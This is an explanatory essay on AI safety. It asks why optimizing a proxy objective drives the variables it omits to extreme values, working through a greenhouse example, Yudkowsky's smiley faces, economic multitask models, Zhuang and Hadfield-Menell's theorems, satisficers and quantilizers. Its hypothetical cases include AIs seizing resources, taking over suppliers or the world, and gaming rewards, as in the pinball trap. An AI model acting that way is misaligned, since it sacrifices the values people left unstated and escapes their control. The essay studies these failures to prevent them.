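# Why optimizing many variables drives the unconstrained ones to extreme values

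## The claim, who made it, and the terms it needs

An optimizer is any process that searches through options for the one that scores highest on some measure. A recurring argument in AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, concerns what a powerful optimizer does to the things its measure leaves out. Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, stated the core of this argument in November 2014. He described a system that optimizes over n variables when its objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* quotes him as saying that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He added that if people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly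 undesirable.

Russell was writing on Edge, an online forum for scientists and other intellectuals, in a discussion of *The Myth Of AI* by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. The essay (Lanier, 2014) argues that talk of machines taking over distracts from the real problem of physical devices that can do harm no matter who or what controls them. Russell thought the danger lay in machines' ability to make high-quality decisions, meaning decisions that serve the machine's goal well. That goal may not match human values, which are very hard to specify, and a capable enough system will try to stay in operation and acquire resources because both help with almost any task. Russell compared the outcome to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which wishes are granted literally. *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (CSER, 2014), a summary by the Centre for the Study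 of Existential Risk in Cambridge, reports his proposed remedy, which is for AI research to aim at intelligence that is provably aligned with human values rather than at intelligence alone.

Russell wrote "often" because he was describing a tendency, not a theorem, and he did not list the conditions under which it holds. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, starts from the same sentence and notes that it is not immediately obvious, since a system with a modest target might not need to change much else.

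### A greenhouse and its variables

In a hypothetical example, an agent (a system that chooses actions) runs a tomato greenhouse for one season. The grower who owns the greenhouse has given the agent only one instruction, to make the yield as large as possible. The agent controls the heating, the watering, the spraying, the budget and the grower's work schedule.

A variable is a feature of the world that can take different values. A complete description of the season would need many more, but this example uses six, labelled x₁ to x₆: the kilograms of tomatoes picked, the air temperature, the water drawn from a well that the neighbours also use, the money spent, the pesticide left on the fruit, and the grower's free time in hours per week. The objective is the function the agent tries to maximize, which here is x₁. In Russell's notation, n is 6 and k is 1.

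The objective does not depend on temperature, even though temperature matters to tomatoes, because temperature affects the score only through the yield. Two seasons with equal yields get equal scores, even if one was sweltering and the other mild.

The feasible set contains all combinations of values that the world's limits allow. The heaters have a maximum output, the well holds only so much water, and a week has about 112 waking hours. Some of these limits apply to one variable at a time and others to combinations. A week of complete leisure for the grower may be possible, and so may a record crop, but not the two together if a record crop takes constant pruning. Rockafellar (2007), in *Fundamentals of Optimization*, defines an optimization problem by just these two ingredients, a function and a set of available choices on which to compare its values. For the general case one can write

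maximize f(x₁, …, xₖ) over all (x₁, …, xₙ) in F,

where f is the objective and F the feasible set. The function f takes k variables and the set F restricts all n.

The grower wants a decent living, some evenings off, tomatoes that are safe to eat, and neighbours who still have water, but picked yield as the objective because it is easy to weigh. Yield is a proxy, meaning an objective that stands in for what people value.

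Suppose the grower anticipates this problem and withdraws the instruction. The agent instead gets the records of twenty past seasons, each with the grower's rating, and has to work out what the grower values. A value hypothesis is a candidate account of those values that is consistent with the records. Two examples are "more tomatoes are better" and "more tomatoes are better, provided the grower has at least twenty free hours a week". If the grower had at least thirty free hours a week in every recorded season, the two hypotheses fit the records equally well. They differ only for seasons with fewer than twenty free hours a week, well below any in the records.

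### "Unconstrained" does not mean unlimited

Russell calls a variable "unconstrained" when the objective does not depend on it, even if the variable has physical limits. The grower's free time, for example, cannot fall below zero or rise above 112 hours, but the objective puts no condition on it. The word can mislead because in mathematics it usually describes a whole problem rather than a single variable. *Optimal Inference for Distributed Detection* (2016) calls a problem unconstrained when it has no constraint set, so the optimizer can choose any combination of real numbers. A clearer name for Russell's kind of variable is an unmentioned variable.

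Those limits are essential to the claim. Suppose we maximize −(x₁ − 3)² over all pairs of real numbers x₁ and x₂. The best x₁ is 3, and x₂ can be anything because it doesn't affect the result, so optimizing doesn't push x₂ to an extreme. The grower's free time is different because free hours and pruning hours come out of the same week.

### The smiling faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, gave an example of the same effect in a goal that sounds kind. *Edge instantiation*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains alignment problems, describes the example. In early work on giving AI good goals, Bill Hibbard suggested the goal of making humans smile, with the intention of making them happy. A system could learn to recognize smiles from pictures. Yudkowsky replied that a sufficiently advanced system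 would instead fill all the space it could reach with molecule-sized smiley faces.

The objective in this story is to maximize the number of smiling faces, with no requirement on their size. Smaller faces use less matter, so the same supply makes more of them. Halving the diameter of a solid face, for example, lets the material for one face make eight. The plan with the most smiles therefore makes each face as small as it can be while still counting as a smile.

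Yudkowsky argues that chance has little to do with the machine choosing the wrong kind of smile. The word "smile" covers many things, and a random misreading could land on any of them, whereas a maximizer systematically heads for one end of the range. Arbital gives a second example, in which a system that optimizes for as much human safety as possible drives human freedom to zero.

In *The Value Learning Problem*, a MIRI technical report, Soares (2015) examines a fuller version of Hibbard's proposal, in which a trained recognizer scores facial expressions, tones of voice and body language. Soares describes possible outcomes along three axes: the number of human-shaped objects that seem happy, their average size, and their average moral worth. Nearly all human experience lies in one small region of this space, where the objects are people about two metres tall who matter morally. The outcomes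 with the most happy-seeming objects lie far outside that region and contain great numbers of small, cheap animatronic figures that trigger the recognizer but have little or no moral worth. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

The machine need not be stupid or malicious for this to happen. Soares locates the fault in the goal, which contains no information about size or moral worth. Yudkowsky's older essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary device that has no mind. Its user wants to rescue an elderly mother from a burning building and sets the device to favour outcomes in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. In a note of May 2024, Yudkowsky objected to readers who took the essay as a prediction that superintelligent machines would fail to understand human values. He said it was about how much one has to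 specify to get a machine to *want* the right thing. Russell made a related point in another essay for Edge, that a machine can become more skilled at maximizing without its decisions becoming any better for people.

### The argument in six steps

The full argument goes further than Russell's sentence. It runs as follows.

1. The objective omits some of the variables that people care about. In the greenhouse it depends on yield and nothing else.
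2. The omitted variables share limits with the ones in the objective. Such a link is a coupling: changing one variable alters what is possible for another. Pruning and leisure compete for the same 112 hours.
3. Strong search, meaning a choice concentrated on the very highest-scoring options, therefore pushes the omitted variables to extremes. If every extra hour of pruning adds even a few grams of tomatoes, the plan with the highest yield leaves the grower no free time.
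4. Many extremes at once make a plan unlike past cases. A season with no free time, a dry well, an empty bank account and the heaviest possible spraying has no counterpart in the grower's records.
5. Value hypotheses fitted to past cases were never separated in that unfamiliar territory. No record shows how the grower would rate such a season, so hypotheses that agree about all twenty real seasons have had no test there.
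6. Search therefore tends to land where the hypotheses may disagree, that is, where they may give the same plan different ratings.

The third step concerns an objective that somebody wrote down, while the fifth concerns values that a system has learned. The same argument applies to both because a system with several hypotheses about values still has to choose a plan by some score. If it acts on the hypothesis it rates most likely, and that hypothesis is "more tomatoes are better", then the score leaves out free time, just as the grower's original instruction did.

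### Who supplies which step

In that sentence, Russell states that the objective leaves variables out and that these often end up at extreme values, but he does not state the coupling that leads from one to the other. Soares does, explaining that an agent with Hibbard's goal considers size and moral worth only insofar as they help to raise the count. To explain the extremes, Soares appeals to linear programming, the branch of mathematics that optimizes linear functions under linear limits. There, a maximum occurs at a corner of the feasible set, and Soares suggests that something similar holds more widely.

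Soares's first step is also broader than the greenhouse example suggests, because the omitted variables may include some that nobody thought of. Bird and Layzell published an experiment in 2002 in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillating circuit. Soares writes that in a simulation containing only the features the designers considered relevant, the algorithm would have produced an ordinary self-contained oscillator. On real hardware, it produced a circuit that used the board's printed tracks as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines.

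The second half of the claim has to be pieced together from several sources. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a MIRI research agenda, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) quote Russell's sentence and then imagine a system that learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 of other objects. Told to make screwdrivers, it might make extremely tiny ones, because they are cheaper and easier to produce. Taylor and colleagues observe that searching for whatever a classifier most confidently rates as a screwdriver leads to edge cases, which the training examples often represent poorly. This is close to the fourth step, the move from extreme to unfamiliar. Arbital makes a similar point, that the tiniest smiling faces are very unlike the ones people had in mind. The idea that several variables go to extremes together comes mostly from Soares, whose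 animatronic figures are unusual in both size and moral worth.

Taylor and colleagues describe learning systems that keep every hypothesis under which the training data were likely enough. Such a system faces an ambiguity, called inductive ambiguity, for as long as more than one hypothesis remains. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the written version of a talk, illustrates this with four different models that all classify eight labelled points on a plane correctly but disagree about a ninth. Soares applies the idea to values. Someone assembling examples might rate real happy people highly and real suffering people poorly, and never think to include a machine that imitates happiness. These examples would fit both caring about happy people and caring about things that look like happy people.

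These authors are least direct about the last step of the argument, from unfamiliar plans to disagreement between hypotheses. MIRI expects edge cases to become more common and more hazardous as systems search a wider range of solutions than people would consider. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article named after Yudkowsky's term, describes how optimizing a proxy selects for cases where the proxy exceeds true value. The argument here needs a gap between two hypotheses, either of which might be true, rather than a gap between a proxy and the truth. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* comes closer, with the hope that a good method for noticing when data support more than one concept would also help catch extreme solutions. Taylor and colleagues similarly propose letting the system build only what is unambiguously a screwdriver. This would exclude the tiny screwdrivers only if the surviving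 hypotheses disagree about the strange objects that the search finds.

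## Why a variable the objective ignores is pushed to a limit

If an objective does not depend on a variable, changing that variable does not directly improve the objective, so the objective alone does not determine where the variable ends up. The pressure comes from the feasible set, where constraints link the variable to others that do affect the objective. This pressure can push the variable down, up or towards some point in between.

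To see which way it acts, take one unmentioned variable, call its value y, and define

v(y) = the highest score the agent can reach while it keeps that variable at y.

For each value of the ignored variable y, let v(y) be the highest objective value the agent can reach by adjusting everything else. A full optimization picks a value of y where v is highest, so the shape of v determines where y ends up.

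Suppose a radio plays in the greenhouse. If the station makes no difference to the yield, v is flat and there is no coupling. A search that starts from the present arrangement and changes only what raises the score will not change the station, while one that picks at random among equally good plans might choose any station.

The grower's free time reduces the hours available for pruning. As long as extra pruning adds tomatoes, v falls steadily as free time rises and is highest at zero free hours.

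Other variables are complements of the yield, meaning that more of one makes more of the other possible. Greenhouse growers use bumblebees to pollinate tomatoes, and v rises with the number of bees as long as another hive adds fruit. The agent therefore keeps adding hives, even if the grower is allergic to stings. Tomatoes do badly in both cold and great heat, so v peaks at a temperature in between. The agent sets the heating there rather than at a limit, though that temperature may be far from what the grower would find comfortable.

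A variable has instrumental slack when v is higher at some value other than the current one. The slack is how far the agent can move the variable to raise its score. If the grower now has thirty free hours a week and v is highest at zero hours, the slack is thirty hours.

### Work that nobody measures

Economists studied the same problem in human employees. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) considered a dispute over whether schools should pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression.

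In the model, a teacher spends effort t₁ on basic skills, which the tests measure, and t₂ on higher-order thinking, which they do not. The function C(t₁, t₂) gives the personal cost of this work to the teacher. The school pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured performance. The teacher increases each kind of effort until one more unit would cost as much as it earns:

C₁(t₁, t₂) = α and C₂(t₁, t₂) = 0.

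Here C₁ and C₂ are the marginal costs, or the cost of slightly more effort of each kind. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, people enjoy work up to a point, so despite the zero, a teacher still puts some effort into higher-order thinking without a bonus and stops where more would become a burden.

When the school raises the bonus, t₁ goes up. The second equation must still hold, and differentiating it gives the response of the unmeasured task:

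dt₂/dt₁ = −C₁₂/C₂₂.

The denominator C₂₂ is positive because each further hour on a task is more tiring than the last. The direction therefore depends on C₁₂, which describes how effort on one task changes the marginal cost of the other. If C₁₂ is zero, the tasks are independent and the bonus does not change t₂. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes and the bonus reduces effort on higher-order thinking. For example, if C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, each extra hour of drilling reduces time on higher-order thinking by half an hour. If C₁₂ is negative, the tasks are complements and the bonus increases effort on both. The same ratio appears in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus, which is smaller when the tasks are substitutes and larger when they are complements.

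In Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme case, the worker cares only about total effort, not how it is divided. A homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. On a fixed wage, the contractor is willing to divide the working day however the homeowner likes. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, makes the contractor put all that effort into speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done with no care at all is worthless to the homeowner, and they conclude that the best contract has no bonus.

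The pressure can also raise a variable that nobody mentioned. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture in economics, Holmström (2016) describes how the American bank Wells Fargo set its branch managers ever tighter sales goals, and some managers opened accounts for customers without telling them. These accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it later paid $185 million in penalties. The lecture also discusses the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, where pressure for measurable exploration results may have crowded out safety. The spill is weaker evidence because, as Holmström acknowledges, there are many different explanations for it.

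Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its output, and the evaluation covers only some of them. They assume that after training the agent still gives each unevaluated quality a positive weight, though a smaller one than the designer would. They prove that these qualities never receive more effort than the designer would choose, and usually receive less.

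Whether effort on the neglected quality falls to zero depends on how much the first few minutes of work achieve. Suppose an agent has eight hours to divide between two qualities, an evaluated one with weight 1 and an unevaluated one with weight 0.1. If quality grows with the square root of the hours, the first minutes are so productive that the neglected quality keeps about 1% of the budget, or roughly five minutes. If quality grows as ln(1 + hours), the first minutes are only moderately productive and the neglected quality gets nothing. An unmentioned variable has a weight of exactly zero, so it gets nothing under either rule.

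Wang and Huang present this under-investment as inevitable, but their model assumes that qualities compete, since each depends only on the effort spent on it and all draw on one budget. They accept that the same effort can improve two qualities, as when careful reasoning makes an answer more accurate and more coherent, and say that this reduces the distortion without removing it. That may be right relative to the designer's ideal. However, an unmeasured quality can still rise above its level before the evaluation existed, as the case of complementary teaching tasks shows.

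### The exchange argument

In the contractor example, the unmeasured task falls to zero because both tasks draw on one pool of effort. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves a similar result for a much wider class of objectives and limits. In its model, a person builds a powerful robot to improve the world but can describe only part of what makes the world good.

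A state of the world is a list of attributes s = (s₁, …, sₙ). The person wants more of each attribute, so anything unwelcome must be represented by its opposite, such as the cleanness of fruit instead of the pesticide on it. The extremes in this model are therefore always low. The person's true utility U(s) is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Each attribute i has a floor bᵢ. A state is feasible if every attribute is at or above its floor and C(s) ≤ 0, where C measures resource use and is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute.

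The robot's objective is a proxy Ũ that depends on only some of the attributes and strictly increases in each of them. The robot changes the state gradually, staying within the feasible set, until the proxy is as close as possible to its highest attainable value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the state changes.

Their Theorem 1 shows that if this process settles down to some final state s*, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its floor in that state.

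The proof works by exchange. Suppose that some ignored attribute i is still above its floor in the final state. The robot can then lower it by a small amount ε without hitting the floor. Because C strictly increases in attribute i, this frees some resources. Because C is continuous, the freed resources are enough to raise an attribute j that the proxy does include by some small amount δ. The new state is

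s′ = s* − εeᵢ + δeⱼ,

where eᵢ and eⱼ stand for one unit of attributes i and j. This state is feasible. The proxy does not register the loss of attribute i, but it does increase with attribute j, so Ũ is higher at s′ than at s*. The original state therefore did not maximize the proxy, which contradicts the assumption that the robot had finished.

For example, the optimizer trades the grower's free time for pruning no matter how much the grower values an hour or how small the gain in tomatoes is.

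The proof relies mainly on the assumption that C strictly increases in every attribute. A cut in any one attribute then frees resources that the robot can spend on any other. Every attribute therefore trades off against every other, which excludes cases like the radio and the bumblebees. The proof also relies on continuity. If the greenhouse could add plants only in whole rows, an hour taken from the grower might not be enough to tend another row, and the agent would gain nothing by taking it.

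The theorem also covers only proxies that leave attributes out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) analyses proxies that include every attribute but weight them wrongly. The theorem further assumes that the proxy stays fixed while the robot works, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider people who revise it along the way.

### A recommender that improves and then gets worse

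Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about four attributes, which are advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content, and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. A sum of squares increases with an attribute only when the attribute is positive, so the calculation below also requires each attribute to be at least zero.

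The best feasible state has all four attributes at 5. The squares then add up to 100 and the total value is 20.

Revenue is easy to measure and engagement quality can be measured at some cost, so the designers build the proxy from these two. The proxy is highest when each equals √50 (about 7.07) and diversity and well-being are both zero. The total value is then about 14.1.

Suppose the system starts with a simple chronological ranking, which is good for diversity and well-being, at (3, 3, 6, 6). The total is 18 at the start, so optimizing the proxy leaves people worse off by nearly 4 points. One route from start to finish looks like this:

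| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Increasing the proxy leaves people better off than they were at the start until it is close to its maximum. The total rises from 18 to a peak of 20 and falls back to 18 only when the proxy reaches about 13.4 out of a possible 14.1. Most of the damage comes at the end. In the last step shown, the proxy gains 0.14 and people lose 1.86.

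The late trades are so bad because the attributes are squared in the limit. When revenue is 7 and diversity is 1, a small increase in revenue uses seven times as much of the limit as the same increase in diversity, so each small cut in diversity allows a revenue increase only a seventh as large. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the true utility gained per unit of resource an attribute's sensitivity. If sensitivity falls as an attribute grows, trades that were worthwhile at first eventually do harm.

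Including more attributes in the proxy raises the final total, from 10 with one attribute to about 17.3 with three, but both proxies still leave people worse off from this starting point. If the system had started at (3, 3, 3, 3), with a total of 12, the original two-attribute proxy would have left them better off, even though it drives diversity and well-being to zero.

### When reaching a limit does harm

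Theorem 1 therefore shows where the ignored attributes end up, but not whether that is bad for the person. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026), a philosophical study of the same model, gives an example where it is harmless. Two features x and y must satisfy x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. If neither feature can go below zero, the robot drives x to zero and y to 5. This is also the best state for the person, because a unit of y is worth two units of x.

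Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a condition to separate the harmful cases from the harmless ones. For every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction leads to states that are either impossible or have U(s) below u. The condition does not involve the floors.

Their Theorem 2 links compactness to harm. Compactness holds if and only if, for every utility level u and every proxy that omits an attribute, optimizing the proxy eventually brings true utility to u or below when the floor under an ignored attribute is low enough. The proof uses the exchange again. Compactness guarantees that one of the feasible states with utility of at least u has the highest proxy score. If the floor allows it, the robot can lower an ignored attribute further from that state and use the freed resources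 to raise an included one. This gives a higher proxy score, so the states the robot eventually approaches must have utility below u.

A second example illustrates the first of Neth's two objections. A person cares about happiness x and beauty y, and their true utility is x + y. Neither variable can be negative, and together they must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Maximizing this proxy pushes y to 0 and x to about 4.25, which makes true utility about 4.25.

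Optimizing the proxy does harm from a start at (3, 3), with a total of 6, but helps slightly from a start at (2, 2), with a total of 4. Compactness holds regardless of the starting point, so it cannot explain the difference. Neth attributes the difference to the floor on beauty, which cannot fall below zero and so limits the loss for the person who starts at (2, 2).

Lowering the floor confirms this. If beauty could fall to −1, x would rise only to 4.29 and the total would drop to 3.29, which is worse than either start. With a floor of −10, x would be 4.32 and the total −5.68. Each further cut in beauty adds less happiness than the one before, but the robot still makes it. Theorem 2 describes worlds like these, where an ignored attribute can become terrible, and is much less informative about a world where the attribute can only run out.

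The other objection is that compactness excludes any true utility that is bounded below. If utility can never fall below 0, then the set in the condition, with u = 0, contains every state with C(s) ≤ 0, and these states extend to lower and lower values without limit. Neth replaces x + y with the function 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks all states in the same order, so the person still prefers (3, 3) to the corner and the robot still goes to the corner. Compactness now fails, although the harm is the same. This objection is hard to answer, because a test for harm should not depend on a choice of scale that leaves every preference unchanged.

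Neth offers two replacements. The weaker one, Minimal Balance, requires at least one ignored feature to be above its floor in every feasible state with the highest true utility. Optimizing the proxy puts all the ignored features at their floors, so under this condition it misses the best state. The happiness and beauty example satisfies the condition, because beauty is 3.32 in the best state. But optimizing the proxy can miss the best state without doing harm, as the start at (2, 2) shows.

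Actual Balance is a stronger condition that compares the outcome with the starting state. It requires that some ignored feature starts above its floor, and that losing it completely would leave the world worse than it was at the start, whatever happened to the other features. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that optimizing the proxy ends in harm. The best feasible state without any beauty has a total of 4.25, so the start at 6 satisfies the condition and the start at 4 does not. The recommender that started at 18 also satisfies it, because no feasible state with zero diversity has a total above 17.3.

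Actual Balance implies harm so directly that it comes close to assuming its conclusion, but it is still useful because people can judge whether it holds in a particular case. A tomato grower, for example, can say whether any crop would be large enough to make giving up every free hour better than life as it is now. Neth argues that such extreme trades are usually worse than the present state of the world, because that state is at least somewhat well-rounded and there is often some reason for the way things are. This argument is least convincing where the present state is very bad. In a village without enough to eat, maximizing food at the expense of all leisure might well be an improvement.

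Actual Balance is also stricter than necessary. If the recommender starts at (4, 4, 4, 4), the total is 16. Losing only diversity could be an improvement, because the other three attributes could then total 17.3. The same is true of well-being, so Actual Balance does not hold. But the two-attribute proxy still causes harm, because it removes both diversity and well-being and ends with a total of 14.1. Harm is guaranteed whenever the starting state is better than every feasible state in which all the ignored features are at their floors together.

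Neth also measures how much value is lost by optimizing a proxy. Ideal proxy loss is the difference in value between the best feasible state and the state the proxy leads to, about 2.4 in the happiness and beauty example. Actual proxy loss is the difference in value between the starting state and the state the proxy leads to. It is 1.75 when starting from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, when starting from (2, 2). Finding out and maximizing what people really value is worthwhile if the value given up to do so is less than the ideal proxy loss. These figures all describe the final state, and we can't tell from Neth's conditions or Theorem 1 how quickly the robot reaches it.

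### How far "every variable" has to be weakened

In Theorem 1, every ignored attribute ends at its minimum because all attributes are assumed to share a constraint. Without that assumption, the function v implies only that an ignored variable goes to the value where the objective does best. That value is a limit if moving the variable in one direction improves the objective across the variable's whole range.

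Probably not all five of the greenhouse's unmentioned variables would reach a limit. Spending rises until the budget is gone or buying more wouldn't help. Water and pesticide rise until more of them would harm the plants, which could happen well before the well runs dry. The temperature goes to the middle of its range. The grower's free time falls to zero only if an exhausted grower still prunes well enough to add tomatoes. If a tired grower starts to break stems, the best yield may come with five or ten free hours a week.

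These values could be far outside anything the grower has experienced, though they are not limits of the feasible set. Losing most of their water would still harm the neighbours, even if some remained in the well.

An agent also cannot push a variable it cannot change. The greenhouse agent can fill the grower's evenings with work because it controls the work schedule, whereas an agent that controlled only the heating could not. Neth notes that such a lack of control might prevent the harm, but thinks it unwise to rely on it lasting.

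On the other hand, complete independence is rarer than it seems. The choice of radio station may not affect the yield, but the radio uses electricity, and the money spent on it could buy fertilizer. An agent that searches finely enough will switch the radio off. The same is true of almost anything that takes money, time or space to maintain, which includes much of what people value. The assumption that everything competes for resources is therefore more reasonable for the attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which are all things people want more of, than for variables in general.

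Complementarity gives an ignored variable some protection. A healthy grower prunes better than a sick one, so an agent that optimizes only yield still has a reason to keep the grower healthy. But it has no reason to make the grower healthier than pruning requires, or to maintain the grower's health after the last tomatoes are harvested.

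## Whether modest goals or weaker search prevent the extremes

The exchange argument describes an agent that keeps trading until nothing can raise its score. A designer might avoid that by giving the agent a more modest goal or making it search less hard. Some critics also doubt that capable agents would ever search this way.

### A target instead of a maximum

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, illustrated the appeal of modest goals with a widget factory. An AI could build widgets conventionally and make 10, work efficiently and make 15, or innovate and make 30. It could also dominate the world's widget industry and make 10,000, or take over the world, devote the universe to widgets and make 10⁶⁰. An AI whose goal is to make as many widgets as possible would choose the last plan. An AI whose goal is to make exactly 15 seems to have no reason to do more than work efficiently.

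Armstrong's objection is that real factories are subject to chance. Let v be the number of widgets and let the score be −(v − 15)², which reaches its highest value, zero, when v is 15. Write m for the average of v under some plan. Since v − 15 = (v − m) + (m − 15), squaring and averaging gives

E[−(v − 15)²] = −Var(v) − (m − 15)².

The cross term drops out because v − m averages to zero. The AI can bring the second term to zero by doing its job normally. The first term rewards it for making output more predictable until the variance is zero.

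Suppose the efficient factory makes 15 widgets on average with a standard deviation of 2, because machines break and deliveries come late. Its score is −4, the same as if it reliably made 13. Spare machines might cut the standard deviation to 0.5, which raises the score to −0.25. To get closer to zero, the AI could take control of its suppliers and then remove people who might get in the way. If the factory missed its target by one widget once in a million runs, its variance would be one millionth, which is as far from ordinary experience as an output of 10,000 widgets, even though the factory still makes an ordinary number of widgets.

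The gains do shrink. The spare machines add 3.75 points to the score, and everything the AI does afterwards can add at most 0.25. If the score also included a penalty for spending money, the AI would soon stop buying equipment. But the penalty would not protect anything it left out, such as the staff's evenings, so the AI would make output more reliable by keeping the staff on call.

A designer could accept any output from 20 to 30 instead of requiring a single number. Only output outside the range then lowers the AI's score, so the AI maximizes the probability of staying inside it.

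### Good enough

Arbital gives an example of this kind of pass-or-fail goal, based on the Sorcerer's Apprentice. An agent has to fill a cauldron, and scores 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Suppose pouring in four buckets succeeds with probability 99.9%. The agent can raise this to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron, in case one of them breaks down or somebody takes water out. The expected score rises by only 0.0009, but nothing else affects the score, so the agent prefers this plan even though it floods the workplace.

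The designer might then build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan above some threshold, such as an expected score of 0.999. Pouring four buckets and shutting down would qualify, but so would flooding the room, and the threshold gives no reason to choose one over the other. Yudkowsky argues that a single maximizing stage anywhere in such an agent can determine which plan it picks. Arbital's example is a component that suggests plans while minimizing disk space. If "keep pouring" takes less space to write down than "pour four buckets, check the level and stop", the first acceptable plan the agent receives may be the one that floods the room. A satisficer might also build a maximizer, since that is one easy way to reach 0.999.

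This argument is weaker than the one about maximizers, which have a reason to go to extremes. A satisficer merely has no reason to avoid them. How often it reaches them depends on how it generates plans, so we can't work that out from its goal alone.

Human appetites suggest that a limited goal is fairly safe when it is easy to satisfy and the agent also wants other things. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* points out that someone can care a lot about food and still be a good person, because most people can now eat cheaply. Almost anyone who had to lie, cheat or steal in order to eat probably would. Well-fed people also don't devote their lives to raising the chance of dinner from 99.9% to 99.99%, presumably because they want to do other things with their time, whereas the agent with the cauldron wants nothing else.

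### Choosing at random from the top tenth

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed weakening the search itself with a design called the quantilizer. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer picks a random action from the top few percent of a base distribution, the spread of actions one would expect before any optimization. The base distribution might weight each action by how likely a human is to take it.

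Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and choose a fraction q. The quantilizer ranks all actions by expected score and keeps the best ones until their combined probability is q. It then picks each of these with probability D(a)/q, where dividing by q makes the probabilities sum to one. It therefore never takes any action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, notes that the method ranges from imitation to maximization. With q = 1 the agent copies the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring action that the base distribution ever produces.

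Now suppose each action has some hidden cost c(a) ≥ 0 that the score leaves out. If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action a, then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ [D(a)/q]c(a) = (1/q) × (expected cost under D).

With q = 0.1, the expected hidden cost is at most ten times its value under the base distribution, and with q = 0.01, at most a hundred times. If one grower in 10,000 would drain the neighbours' well to get a bigger crop, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a one in 1,000 chance of draining it. A maximizer is certain to drain it if that gives the highest yield.

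The bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten one in it. A random pick is probably fine even if nobody has inspected the apples, while a hard search for some special quality might turn up only bad ones. Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee. If a strategy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, all the hidden cost might come from that action.

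The guarantee assumes that whatever the score leaves out can only do harm. Carey shows that the guarantee fails if the omitted part can also be hugely beneficial. For example, a grower might habitually leave a vent open, which slightly reduces the tomato crop but keeps the greenhouse from filling with fumes. A quantilizer that drops the lowest-scoring 90% of behaviour could drop this habit too. If hidden benefits and hidden harms can both be unlimited, only pure imitation keeps any guarantee.

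Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed proxy. In one, a car in a valley should reach a finish line on a hill, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot should hop forward, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward. The third is a pinball game in which a player can score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it, got a high proxy score and a low true score on all three. The quantilizers got better true scores than ordinary reinforcement learning did. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation of the human players at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The pinball result is the most disappointing, because pinball was the only task where the theory gives a guarantee.

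Repeated decisions weaken the bound because the factors of 1/q multiply. If an agent quantilizes ten decisions separately with q = 0.1, some sequences of ten actions can become up to ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to problems with many steps and gives an algorithm that finds the quantilizing policy about as easily as ordinary optimization finds the best one.

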